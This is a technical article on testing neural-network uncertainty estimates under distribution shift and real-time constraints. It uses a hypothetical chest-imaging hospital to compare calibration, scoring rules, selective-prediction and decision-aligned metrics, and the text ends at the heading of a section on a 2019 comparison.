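# The missing standard for testing deep learning uncertainty estimates in real-time deployment

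## Uncertainty estimates and the conditions of live use

Deep learning fits neural networks, which are functions with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called weights, to collections of examples. A trained network turns an input such as an X-ray image into a prediction. Many systems also output an uncertainty estimate, which is a number, set, interval or distribution that indicates how far the prediction may be wrong. Its main use is to decide when a machine should hand a case over. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car that should rely more on its other sensors for braking when its obstacle detector cannot give a confident answer. This helps only if the uncertainty estimate is still reliable on the road, on data that nobody had when engineers built the detector.

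In a hypothetical example, a hospital trains a network on chest images from its only scanner. Each image has one of three labels: clear, bacterial pneumonia or collapsed lung.

### What a network outputs

For each image the network computes one raw score per label. The softmax function then turns the scores z into positive numbers that add up to one:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The softmax function converts scores of 4, 1 and 0 for pneumonia, clear and collapsed lung into probabilities of 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The top figure is usually called the network's confidence, but softmax does not ensure that it equals the patient's chance of having pneumonia. Doubling every score keeps the labels in the same order but raises the top probability to 99.7%. Which figure is closer to the truth depends on how often the network errs on images like this one, which softmax does not measure.

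Training tends to inflate the scores. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, so once a network labels nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the loss further only by making its probabilities more extreme. Guo and colleagues observed this in a 110-layer network trained on CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its probabilities got worse. A similar network ended with an average gap of 16.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Such a network is badly calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities don't match observed frequencies. If a network is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes at 80% confidence are right.

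That finding is now somewhat dated. In their survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026) note that newer networks are often better calibrated from the start than the ones that prompted this research. Unfamiliar inputs expose a different weakness. In *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021) describe a network trained on cats and dogs that receives a picture of a bird. An even split between the two labels would be sensible but is unlikely, because the bird's features may fit "cat" poorly and "dog" worse, and softmax must divide the full 100% between them.

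Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a large family of networks can be almost 100% confident on inputs far from the training data. These networks are built from ReLU units, which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region the scores are linear functions of the input. As almost any input is multiplied by larger and larger factors, it eventually stays in one region, where the differences between scores grow without limit and the confidence in one label approaches 100%. Pixel values have a ceiling, so the theorem does not directly cover images, but the same behaviour occurs with them. Gawlikowski and colleagues show a network trained on handwritten digits that assigns high confidence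 to the wrong digit once the digit is rotated.

### Ways of getting an uncertainty estimate

The plain softmax probability costs nothing beyond the prediction itself, and researchers use it as the baseline for everything else.

Temperature scaling corrects it by dividing all scores by a single number, the temperature T, which engineers choose using labelled examples kept out of training. With T = 2, the 93.6% above becomes 73.6%, and the predicted label stays the same. Guo and colleagues used this method to cut the 16.5-point gap on the CIFAR-100 network to 1.3 points. They assumed that the examples used to fit T and the later test examples come from the same distribution. Much of the correction is lost when that assumption fails. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer and colleagues, 2021) reports that, after temperature scaling, calibration error rose under changed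 data for every model tested.

Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a training technique that switches off random units in the network. In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) proposed keeping dropout on at prediction time and running the same input through the network many times. The average of the outputs is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty estimate. The method requires no retraining if the network already uses dropout, but Gillis and Trappenberg report that the spread tends to be too small far from the training data.

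A deep ensemble gets its spread of predictions from separate networks. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train several copies of a network, five by default, from different random starting weights and average their probabilities. Gillis and Trappenberg call the method the de facto gold standard, but note that its lead narrows once the individual networks are properly calibrated. Five networks also need five times the computing and memory of one.

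Single-pass methods try to avoid that extra computation. In *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) observe that an ordinary classifier bases its confidence on an input's distance from the boundary between labels, when it should use the distance from the training data. Their method, SNGP, constrains the network so that dissimilar inputs stay far apart in its internal representation, and replaces the last layer with a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the training examples. In their tests, SNGP performed nearly as well as a deep ensemble and took about as long to run as a single network.

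Conformal prediction works on top of any of these and returns a set of labels. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a procedure that uses about 500 labelled cases not seen in training. Each case gets a score, which is one minus the probability that the network gave the correct label. For 90% coverage (the share of cases in which the set contains the true label), the threshold q is the 451st smallest of the 500 scores. The set for each new case then contains every label with a probability of at least 1 − q. These sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time, however poor the network, provided the new cases are exchangeable with the 500, meaning that their order carries no information. However, a poor network produces sets too large to be useful. The 90% is also an average over all patients,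 so coverage for children could be 70% while the guarantee still held.

### Noise and lack of knowledge

A blurred scan may hold too little detail to tell pneumonia from a healthy lung, and more training examples would not add that detail. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the measurements and labels. If nearly all the training images showed adults, the network's prediction for a sharp scan of a child is also uncertain, because its weights are based on too little evidence. Researchers call this uncertainty from lack of knowledge epistemic.

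The usual formula for separating noise from lack of knowledge uses entropy, a measure of how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction is the total uncertainty. The average of the members' own entropies counts as noise, and the remainder, which measures disagreement between members, counts as lack of knowledge. In an ensemble of two networks choosing between pneumonia and a clear lung, if both output 50/50, the total is one bit, all of it noise. If one gives pneumonia a probability of 100% and the other gives it 0%, the average is again 50/50 and the total is again one bit, but all of it is disagreement. The hospital would buy a better scanner in the first case and collect more training images in the second.

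The distinction is less firm than it looks. *Position* (2025), which calls for a reassessment of these concepts, considers such a pair of certain and contradictory models. The lack of knowledge is as large as it can be when measured by disagreement, but close to zero under a rival definition, in which it shrinks as models are ruled out, because only two are left. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the entropy formula only estimates how much uncertainty further data would remove, and can estimate it badly.

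Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that more data of the same kind may not reduce epistemic uncertainty at all. In Young's construction, all training examples come from one place, where labels are coin flips, while the label at a second place equals a hidden bit. Even a million examples from the first place would not reduce the uncertainty about the hidden bit, which a single example from the second would reveal. A hospital is in a similar position if it keeps adding images from its old scanner to learn about a new one. Young also shows that ensemble disagreement can fall to zero under some training conditions while the real uncertainty remains unchanged.

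Uncertainty estimates are hard to test because, as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues remark, the true uncertainty is usually not available for comparison. Later events show whether a patient had pneumonia, but not how much of the doubt was due to noise. A test can therefore score the whole estimate against outcomes much more reliably than it can score the division of that estimate into noise and other sources of doubt.

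### How live data come to differ

Distribution shift occurs when the distribution P(x, y) of images x and their correct labels y differs between a model's training data and the data it receives in live use. The difference can arise at several points.

If the hospital buys a second scanner, its patients and their diseases stay the same, but the contrast and grain of the images change. This change in inputs is called covariate shift. Castro and colleagues, in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, call it acquisition shift when scanners or imaging protocols are the cause. Changes in the inputs can be hard to identify even in hindsight. *The silent trial* reports on a kidney-imaging model whose performance dropped steeply when its developers tried it on new patients at the hospital. Those patients were younger than the ones in the training data (an average of 35 weeks, compared with 61), more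 of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side, and the images looked different despite identical preprocessing. Giving the model the patient's age and the side of the kidney helped only a little.

Pneumonia becomes more common in winter, while the scanner stays the same. This change in class frequencies, called prevalence shift, distorts the probabilities from even a perfectly calibrated network. If pneumonia made up 10% of the training images and now makes up 30%, its odds have risen from 1:9 to 3:7, a factor of almost 3.9. An image that correctly got a 50% probability of pneumonia before should now get 79%. Differences between hospitals can be far larger. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses*, 36 of 78 test cases were malignant at one site, 27 of 103 at another and 447 of 449 in a third collection.

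The relation between input and outcome can also change, which the literature often calls concept drift. If the hospital adopts a stricter definition of pneumonia, the same image gets a different label, and Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy short of relabelling. Changes in treatment have a similar effect. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes a model that predicts deaths from COVID-19 and was trained on patients treated before there was a vaccine. After vaccination, it would dangerously overestimate the risk. Entirely new classes can also appear. In early 2020, some chest images showed COVID-19, which no network had as a label. Such an image is an out-of-distribution input, and any label the invented hospital's network predicts for it is wrong.

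The right correction depends on which kind of shift has occurred. Multiplying the odds by 3.9 is right for a pneumonia season, but if the extra pneumonia predictions come from the new scanner's contrast, the same correction makes the predicted probabilities worse. *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that this mix-up can drastically damage calibration. Staff may not notice a shift at all, since, as *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* argues, hospitals may not routinely record things like image quality once a model is in use. Losses in accuracy are also common. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% were less accurate on external data.

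### What "real time" means

Three conditions hide in the phrase "real-time deployment", and they cause different trouble.

A prediction and its uncertainty estimate must arrive within a time budget, the longest delay after which they are still useful. Suppose the radiographer needs the result within two seconds, while the patient is still in position for a repeat image, and one pass through the network takes 0.6 seconds. A five-network ensemble that runs its members one after another takes three seconds and misses the deadline. Running them in parallel solves this but requires more hardware, and Gal and Ghahramani make the same point about dropout passes. Liu and colleagues report that memory and computing requirements limit the use of ensembles in real-time industrial settings.

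Data also arrive in a sequence that changes over time. The scanner's manufacturer updates its software in March, pneumonia peaks and recedes, and one patient returns for four scans in a week. The order of the data therefore carries information, which violates an assumption of the conformal guarantee. A calibration temperature fitted in January may be wrong by April, and nobody knows on the day of the software update whether it is.

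Finally, labels come late or not at all. A laboratory culture may confirm bacterial pneumonia after some days (the label delay). A patient sent home after a scan is read as clear may never return, in which case no one learns whether the reading was correct. *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* describes tracking the model's performance over time as a safeguard, but says this is hard because someone has to keep labelling new cases.

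The hospital would ordinarily test its network on 5,000 old images with confirmed diagnoses. It would shuffle them, use half to fit the temperature or the conformal threshold, and score the other half overnight. The overnight run has no deadline, so an ensemble's slowness doesn't affect its score. Shuffling puts images from before and after the March update into both halves, which makes them exchangeable, so the test will show the 90% coverage. Every image has its label before the test begins, because the hospital left out the patients whose diagnosis it never learned.

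Researchers have many ways to produce an uncertainty estimate but no agreed way to test one under the conditions in which people rely on it. Much of the published evidence comes from stored, fully labelled test sets, often with artificial changes such as rotation or added brightness. A hospital can use this evidence to find out whether an ensemble beat temperature scaling on altered photographs, but not which of the two would stay calibrated through a software update, within a two-second time limit and with a third of the diagnoses missing. The field lacks an evaluation protocol for that situation, with a full set of rules for data, splits, permitted tuning, metrics, repeats, computing budget and reporting. Whether a single protocol could serve a hospital scanner, a self-driving car and a chatbot is an open question.

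## What makes an uncertainty estimate good

The usual measures for uncertainty estimates can rank two models in opposite orders. Suppose two networks each label 1,000 chest images. Model A gives every label a confidence of 0.80 and gets 800 right. Model B gives 700 labels a confidence of 0.99 and gets 679 right (97%). It gives the other 300 a confidence of 0.60 and gets 120 right (40%).

Model A's confidence matches its accuracy exactly, while model B is overconfident in both groups. Yet a radiologist with time to check 300 images would rather have B. Checking B's 300 least confident labels leaves an error rate of 3% among the other 700. Model A's confidence doesn't help the radiologist choose which images to check, so the error rate among the other 700 stays at about 20%.

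| Measure, applied to whether each label is right | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (higher is better) | 80.0% | 79.9% |
| Expected calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.074 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.160 | 0.105 |
| Negative log-likelihood (lower is better) | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Area under the risk-coverage curve (lower is better) | 0.200 | 0.059 |

### Calibration

Calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, requires for every probability p that

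P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

Here f(X) is the model's probability for input X, and Y is 1 if the event happens. The event may be a disease or, as in the table, a correct label. The definition does not depend on the order of the cases, so a model that is overconfident in January and underconfident in June can still look calibrated over the year.

The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the predictions into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and average the gaps between accuracy and mean confidence:

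ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of predictions in bin b. For model B this gives 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.074.

Model A gets its perfect score without using the images. A program that printed 0.80 next to every label would get the same score. In *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities*, Ferrer and Ramos (2024) use this case to criticize calibration metrics in general, because a system that always outputs the base rate (the overall frequency of the event) is perfectly calibrated but useless.

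Binning also distorts the ECE. Suppose a model gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.92 and is right on 98% of them, and gives the other half 0.98 and is right on 92%. Both groups fall into the bin from 0.9 to 1.0, where mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.95. The ECE is zero, although every confidence is off by six points. Narrower bins would reveal the error, but they hold fewer predictions, so chance alone can produce a gap between confidence and accuracy. In a bin of 100 predictions with a true accuracy of 80%, the observed accuracy is off by about three points on average. The standard estimate is therefore positive even for a perfectly calibrated model, as *V-ECE* (2026) notes. It also falls as the test set grows, according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), so values from test sets of different sizes are hard to compare. Bins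 with equal numbers of predictions have less bias, as *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) reports, but they don't eliminate it.

Removing the bins doesn't solve the problem either. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) points out that the exact, unbinned ECE can jump when predictions barely change. For example, a dataset might contain two equally common kinds of image, one that always means pneumonia and one that never does. A model that gives both kinds a probability of 50% has an ECE of zero. If it gives 50.1% to the first kind and 49.9% to the second, its predictions are slightly better, but its ECE is now 0.499. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) adds that, without assumptions about the data, no estimator of the squared version of this error is guaranteed to approach the true value.

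With three or more labels, the common version of ECE checks only the confidence in the top label. A network could always divide the remaining probability between "clear" and "collapsed lung" in the wrong proportions without affecting its ECE.

### Sharpness and coverage

Sharpness is how concentrated the predictions are, regardless of the outcomes. The measure is average width for intervals, the number of labels for sets, and often entropy for probabilities. Sharpness is useful only alongside calibration, because a model that gives every label it predicts a confidence of 1.00 is as sharp as possible, however often it is wrong.

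Coverage is the share of predicted intervals or sets that contain the true value. It is measured at one chosen level, such as 90%, whereas a calibrated distribution has correct coverage at every level. A procedure can trivially achieve exactly 90% coverage by returning all possible labels for nine patients out of ten and an empty set for the tenth. A coverage figure therefore means little without the size of the sets.

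### Scores for the whole prediction

A proper scoring rule is a score whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true belief. The Brier score, which is the mean squared error of the probabilities, is one:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

If the true chance of an event is 70%, a forecast of q has an expected Brier score of 0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q², which is lowest at q = 0.7. With more than two labels, the score is the sum of the squared errors over all labels. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) divides that sum by the number of labels, but other researchers do not, so published Brier scores can differ by a factor equal to the number of labels.

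The Brier score splits into three parts. If ȳ is the overall frequency of the event, and all predictions in a bin are equal, then

Brier = ȳ(1 − ȳ) − Σ_b (n_b / n)(acc(b) − ȳ)² + Σ_b (n_b / n)(conf(b) − acc(b))²

The first term, uncertainty, depends only on the outcomes. The second, resolution, is subtracted and measures how well the predictions separate cases with different outcomes. The third, reliability, is the squared calibration gap. Model A scores 0.160 − 0 + 0 = 0.160, and model B scores 0.161 − 0.068 + 0.012 = 0.105. Model B does better because its gain from resolution is much larger than its small loss from miscalibration.

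The Brier score barely penalizes a model for missing rare events. If a disease is present in one scan out of 1,000, a model that always gives it a probability of zero has a Brier score of 0.001, which looks excellent.

Negative log-likelihood, or log loss, has the opposite weakness:

NLL = −(1/n) Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ)

where pᵢ(yᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. It has no upper limit. If model B gave its 700 confident labels 0.999999 instead of 0.99, its Brier score would stay at 0.105, but its log loss would rise from 0.33 to 0.52, which is worse than model A's 0.50. The 21 confident errors would account for more than half of the total. At a confidence of exactly 1, a single error makes the log loss infinite. Ovadia and colleagues list this emphasis on extreme probabilities as a drawback, but Ferrer and Ramos consider it a reason to prefer log loss where the stakes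 are high.

Neither score shows directly how much of a model's loss comes from miscalibration. Ferrer and Ramos suggest recalibrating the model and reporting how much its score improves. For model B, replacing 0.99 with 0.97 and 0.60 with 0.40 lowers the Brier score from 0.105 to 0.092, a gain of 12%. They prefer to fit the correction on separate data, because a correction fitted to the test cases exaggerates the gain. They also divide each score by the score of the best forecast that ignores the inputs. Model A then gets exactly 1, which means it does no better than that forecast, and model B gets 0.65.

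For numerical outcomes, such as days in hospital, a common choice is the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS). If F(z) is the predicted probability that the outcome is at most z, then

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1[y ≤ z])² dz = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|

where X and X′ are independent draws from the forecast. The integral adds up the Brier scores of the yes/no forecasts "at most z" over every threshold z. Suppose a patient stays seven days. A forecast of exactly five days scores 2, the absolute error. A forecast that puts half its probability on four days and half on eight scores 2 − 1 = 1. The CRPS has the units of the outcome, and this is its main defect when researchers average it. The same proportional error counts ten times as much for a 30-day stay as for a three-day stay, so a few long-stay patients can decide which model wins. It is also lenient towards false certainty, since the five-day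 forecast allowed for no error at all and still lost only two points.

### Ranking errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs

Under selective prediction, a model answers only when its uncertainty is low enough and leaves the other cases to someone else. A good uncertainty estimate for this purpose gives wrong answers lower confidence than right ones. Halving every confidence would ruin calibration but leave this ranking unchanged.

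"Coverage" has a different meaning here, namely the share of cases that the model answers. The risk R(κ) is the error rate among the answered cases when the model answers the most confident share κ. The area under the risk-coverage curve averages this risk over all shares:

AURC = ∫₀¹ R(κ) dκ

Model A has a risk of 0.20 at every share, the same as a model that rejects cases at random, so its AURC is 0.20. Model B's risk is 0.03 up to a share of 0.7 and then rises to 0.201, which gives an AURC of 0.059.

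*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) argues that AURC puts too much weight on errors made with high confidence. An error on the most confident of 1,000 predictions enters the error rate at every share of accepted cases, including the smallest shares, where there are few or no other cases. It therefore adds about eleven times as much to the AURC as an error at rank 500. The paper's alternative divides the number of uncaught errors by all cases, including rejected ones, which reduces that ratio to about two. Switching to it substantially changed the ranking of methods on five of the paper's six datasets.

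The AURC also depends on how it is computed. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that a widely used AURC program treated tied confidences as if they had an order, which adds noise. This problem is relevant to model A, whose confidences are all tied. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling predictions from several test runs can give a noticeably different AURC from averaging over the runs.

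The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) also scores the ranking. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct label has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Model A gets 0.5 and model B gets 0.87. Unlike AURC, AUROC does not depend on how many errors there are, so an inaccurate classifier can score higher than an accurate one.

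Researchers also use AUROC to test whether uncertainty picks out unfamiliar inputs. They mix ordinary test images with unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) ones and compute the chance that an unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one. *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) explains that researchers use such tasks as a substitute for true values of epistemic uncertainty, which are not available. The result depends on which unfamiliar images the researchers choose. If the ordinary images are of chests, for example, photographs of house numbers are much easier to pick out than chest images of a new disease.

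An uncertainty estimate that is good for catching errors can be bad for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A badly blurred scan of an ordinary patient should get high uncertainty if the aim is to catch errors, but low uncertainty if the aim is to detect unfamiliar inputs. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) sets out the best possible uncertainty score for each of several tasks. Total uncertainty, which includes noise, is best for avoiding errors. Epistemic uncertainty, which excludes noise, is best for avoiding regret, the loss beyond what a perfect model would incur. A method can therefore do better than others on one task and worse on another even when the test is sound.

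### Value for a decision

Suppose that a radiologist's check costs one unit and always finds the right answer, while an uncaught error costs 2, 10 or 50 units. A user who takes the confidences at face value requests a check whenever the error cost times (1 − confidence) exceeds one. The total cost for 1,000 images is then:

| Cost of an uncaught error | Model A | Model B | Model B, recalibrated |
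|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 400 | 402 | 342 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 510 | 510 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1,000 |

Model B is far better when an error costs 10 units, and model A is better when it costs 50. At 50, B's confidence of 0.99 implies an expected loss of 0.5 units per image, so the user skips the check. But B's real error rate is 3%, so the real expected loss is 1.5 units. A score that ignores the cost of errors cannot rank the two models correctly in every row.

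Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, turn this observation into a criterion for metrics. They consider a family of decisions that differ in some parameter θ, such as the relative cost of two kinds of error. The utility U_θ(f, y) is what a user gains, given true outcomes y, by taking the action that looks best according to the predictions f. A metric M, for which lower values are better, is decision-aligned with the family if some weighting π over the decisions, called a prior, satisfies

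h(M(f, y)) = ∫ −U_θ(f, y) π(θ) dθ for all predictions f

where h is a strictly increasing function that may depend on y. Schneider and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to a statement about rankings: the metric puts any two sets of predictions in the same order as their weighted average cost would, and ties them only when those costs are equal.

A doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for pneumonia can err by treating a healthy patient or missing a sick one. If the harms of these errors are scaled to c and 1 − c, the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of pneumonia exceeds c. If a miss is nine times as bad as needless treatment, c is 0.1.

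For a sick patient with predicted probability f, the user withholds treatment at every cost ratio c above f and incurs a loss of 1 − c. If every c gets a weight of 2, the total loss is the integral of 2(1 − c) from f to 1. This equals (1 − f)², the patient's Brier score, so the Brier score treats every cost ratio as equally likely. With a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)), the same calculation gives −log f, the log loss. Both results are decades old. Schneider and colleagues extend the analysis to other metrics and to two further decisions, whether to abstain from a numerical prediction for a penalty λ and which k cases to pick from a large pool.

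| Metric | Treat or not, cost ratio c | Abstain or not, cost λ | Pick the top k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | weight 1/(c(1 − c)) | weight proportional to 1/λ², above a minimum λ | not aligned |
| Brier score | equal weight on all c | does not apply | not aligned |
| Accuracy | all weight on c = 0.5 | does not apply | only if k includes every case |
| Mean squared error | does not apply | all weight on infinite λ | not aligned |
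| ECE, AURC, AUROC for errors | not aligned | not aligned | not aligned |

ECE and the ranking scores fail because of what Schneider and colleagues call the separability barrier. In the first two kinds of decision, the total loss is a sum over patients, so whether changing one patient's prediction is an improvement cannot depend on the predictions for the others. With ECE, it can. Suppose that 55% of the patients in a bin have pneumonia. Raising one patient's probability from 52% to 58% increases the ECE if the bin's average prediction was already 55%, but lowers it if the average was 53%. In a ranking score, the effect of a change depends on which other patients the patient moves past. When the decision is to pick the top k, the total loss is not a sum of this kind, but the metrics still fail because they respond to predictions for cases that nobody picked.

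Schneider and colleagues call the priors of the aligned metrics pathological. Log loss puts unlimited weight on decisions in which one kind of error is almost harmless, and accuracy assumes both kinds are equally bad. Their replacement, the prior-weighted utility metric, is the right-hand side of the definition with an openly chosen prior. For yes/no decisions, they use a Beta(2, 10) distribution, which peaks at c = 0.1. Its middle 90% runs from misses 29 times as bad as false alarms to misses 1.7 times as bad. For picking cases from a pool, their prior peaks at the top 1%. All such metrics are proper scoring rules.

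### The evidence for decision-aligned metrics

To test these metrics, Schneider and colleagues trained ten models to predict yes/no outcomes and ten to predict numerical ones, using five small public datasets for each type of outcome. They ranked the models by each metric and by the utility of decisions made with them, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones.

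For yes/no decisions, the prior-weighted metric had the highest median agreement on all five datasets, between 0.58 and 0.80. Log loss was close, at 0.50 to 0.69, and ECE ranged from 0.16 to 0.61. The gap was much wider for abstaining from numerical predictions, where the new metric reached 0.33 to 0.92. Log loss varied from 0.81 on a dataset of building energy use to −0.48 on one of wine quality, where it tended to rank the less useful models higher. Results were weakest for picking the top cases among yes/no outcomes, where the metric designed for that task reached 1.00 on one dataset but only 0.24, 0.09 and −0.11 on three others.

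Part of this advantage is built in, because the researchers drew the decision costs from the same priors that define their metrics. When they tried other costs by moving the peak for yes/no decisions from 10% to 90%, agreement fell slightly, but the metric remained among the best.

Their three case studies are a more independent test. In one, a Belgian wind farm sells electricity a day ahead and bids only when its forecast is certain enough. Two prior-weighted metrics had a median agreement of 0.16 with the profits, compared with 0.09 for mean squared error, −0.16 for log loss and −0.24 for ECE. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile included zero for both new metrics, although Schneider and colleagues describe the agreement as stable and positive. In credit approval the matching metric agreed best with the financial result, and in peer-to-peer lending it came second. The experiments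 are good evidence against relying on ECE or log loss alone, but weaker evidence for these particular replacements.

### Who sets the costs

A benchmark that uses a proper scoring rule to rank models for yes/no outcomes must assume something about costs, because every such rule is a weighted average over cost ratios. To avoid this assumption, some statisticians plot the loss at every cost ratio instead of producing a single ranking, and leave the choice to the reader. The curves often cross, as they do for models A and B, and then neither model is better at every cost ratio.

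Whether the hidden priors are pathological is more debatable. Schneider and colleagues scale the two costs so that they add up to one. Ferrer and Ramos scale them as 1/c for a miss and 1/(1 − c) for a false alarm, and with those costs log loss weights every c equally, while the Brier score gives less weight to values near 0 and 1. The metrics are the same in both cases, but the implied weights depend on how the costs are scaled. If more is at stake when one error is much worse than the other, as with a deadly disease and a cheap treatment, the weights in log loss look reasonable.

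The verdict "not aligned" also depends on the decisions being studied. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that AURC estimates the expected error rate when the share of answered cases is drawn uniformly at random. AURC is therefore aligned, by Schneider and colleagues' definition, with the decision of a hospital whose radiologists can check a fixed share of images. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) use the same distinction in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*. They recommend proper scoring rules when each decision stands alone, and ranking scores when a fixed quota, such as the number of intensive-care beds, makes the decisions depend on one another.

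Another premise is that users take the probabilities at face value. If a hospital noticed that 3% of the predictions to which model B assigned a probability of 0.99 were wrong, it would adjust its threshold, and B's disadvantage in the bottom row of the cost table would disappear.

Benchmark designers are poorly placed to judge how much harm each kind of error will do. Misses are usually worse than false alarms in disease screening, but the reverse is true for spam filters. Flores and colleagues point out that even within prostate screening, patients differ in how they weigh the risk of death against the side effects of needless treatment. They propose a version of the Brier score that averages only over a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20% for treatment. Clinicians can agree on such a range more easily than on a single number. Schneider and colleagues recommend stating the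 prior, using at least two kinds of decision and also reporting the conventional metrics, partly because a strategically chosen prior could favour a particular model. A simpler safeguard is to publish every prediction with its outcome, as Ovadia and colleagues did with their models' predictions, so that a hospital can weigh the errors by its own priorities.

### Calibration as a goal in itself

Ferrer and Ramos argue that calibration metrics should not be used to judge a finished system. Calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for good decisions, proper scoring rules already account for it, and developers can usually fix poor calibration with a simple correction.

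The case for calibration is that a probability of 30% from a calibrated model means the same to a doctor, a patient and an insurer, whatever each of them has at stake. To see why, suppose each patient's real outcome is replaced with a simulated one, drawn with the model's own probability. If the model is calibrated, nobody who sees only the probabilities and the outcomes can tell the simulated records from the real ones. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* proves that the exact expected calibration error (ECE) equals the statistical distance between the distributions of real and simulated records.

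Calibration also protects users whose costs nobody foresaw. Ferrer and Ramos themselves show that taking calibrated probabilities at face value leads to the best decisions possible from the model's output alone. In the cost table, users of model A never incur a higher cost than they would by checking every image or none, whichever has the lower cost. At an error cost of 50, users of model B incur 350 units more than if they had ignored the model and checked every image.

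Miscalibration is easy to repair in a laboratory with plenty of labelled data. After a distribution shift, the old correction may no longer fit, and Ferrer and Ramos note that such a shift seems to harm calibration more than it harms the model's ability to tell classes apart. A hospital whose diagnoses arrive weeks late cannot refit the correction on the day its scanner changes, and its staff must act on the model's probabilities in the meantime. A test for live use therefore has to measure calibration separately, even if log loss or a prior-weighted metric decides which model to install.

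## Why researchers test on rotated, brightened and corrupted data

Researchers need shifted data with known labels to test whether a network stays calibrated under distribution shift, and the easiest way to get it is to alter the labelled test set they already have. The hospital in the running example could brighten its test images by 10%, keep the diagnoses unchanged and run the network again, then repeat this at 20%, 30% and 40%. Plotting accuracy and average confidence against brightness shows whether they fall together. If accuracy drops from 90% to 70% while average confidence drops only from 90% to 88%, the network has become overconfident by 18 points.

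Rotating, brightening or corrupting data creates a synthetic shift. A transformation c of strength s changes the input of each labelled example but keeps its label, turning (x, y) into (cₛ(x), y). A natural shift, by contrast, comes from data collected elsewhere or later.

### The corruption benchmarks

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the set of altered images that became the usual choice. It was made by applying 15 kinds of corruption to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The corruptions are forms of noise, blur, weather and digital effects, and many imitate a physical cause, such as a moving camera or ice on a lens. Each corruption has five levels of severity, so every photograph has 75 altered copies.

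The quantity that Hendrycks and Dietterich want to estimate is

E_{c∼C} [ P_{(x,y)∼D} ( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

This is the accuracy of classifier f on corrupted photographs, averaged over corruptions c and weighted by how often each occurs in the world. The benchmark doesn't include those frequencies. It divides a network's error on each of 15 kinds of corruption by that of AlexNet, an older network, and averages the ratios with equal weight. By this measure, ResNet-50, a newer network, had 77% of AlexNet's error. But ResNet-50 also made fewer errors on clean photographs, 23.9% against 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how far errors rose above the clean level, newer networks were no more robust than AlexNet.

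"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" discourages training on its 15 corruptions and asks anyone who does to disclose it, because the benchmark is meant to test how networks handle corruptions they have not seen before. The paper notes that people handle unfamiliar changes to images well, such as a new Instagram filter.

### The 2019 comparison of uncertainty methods

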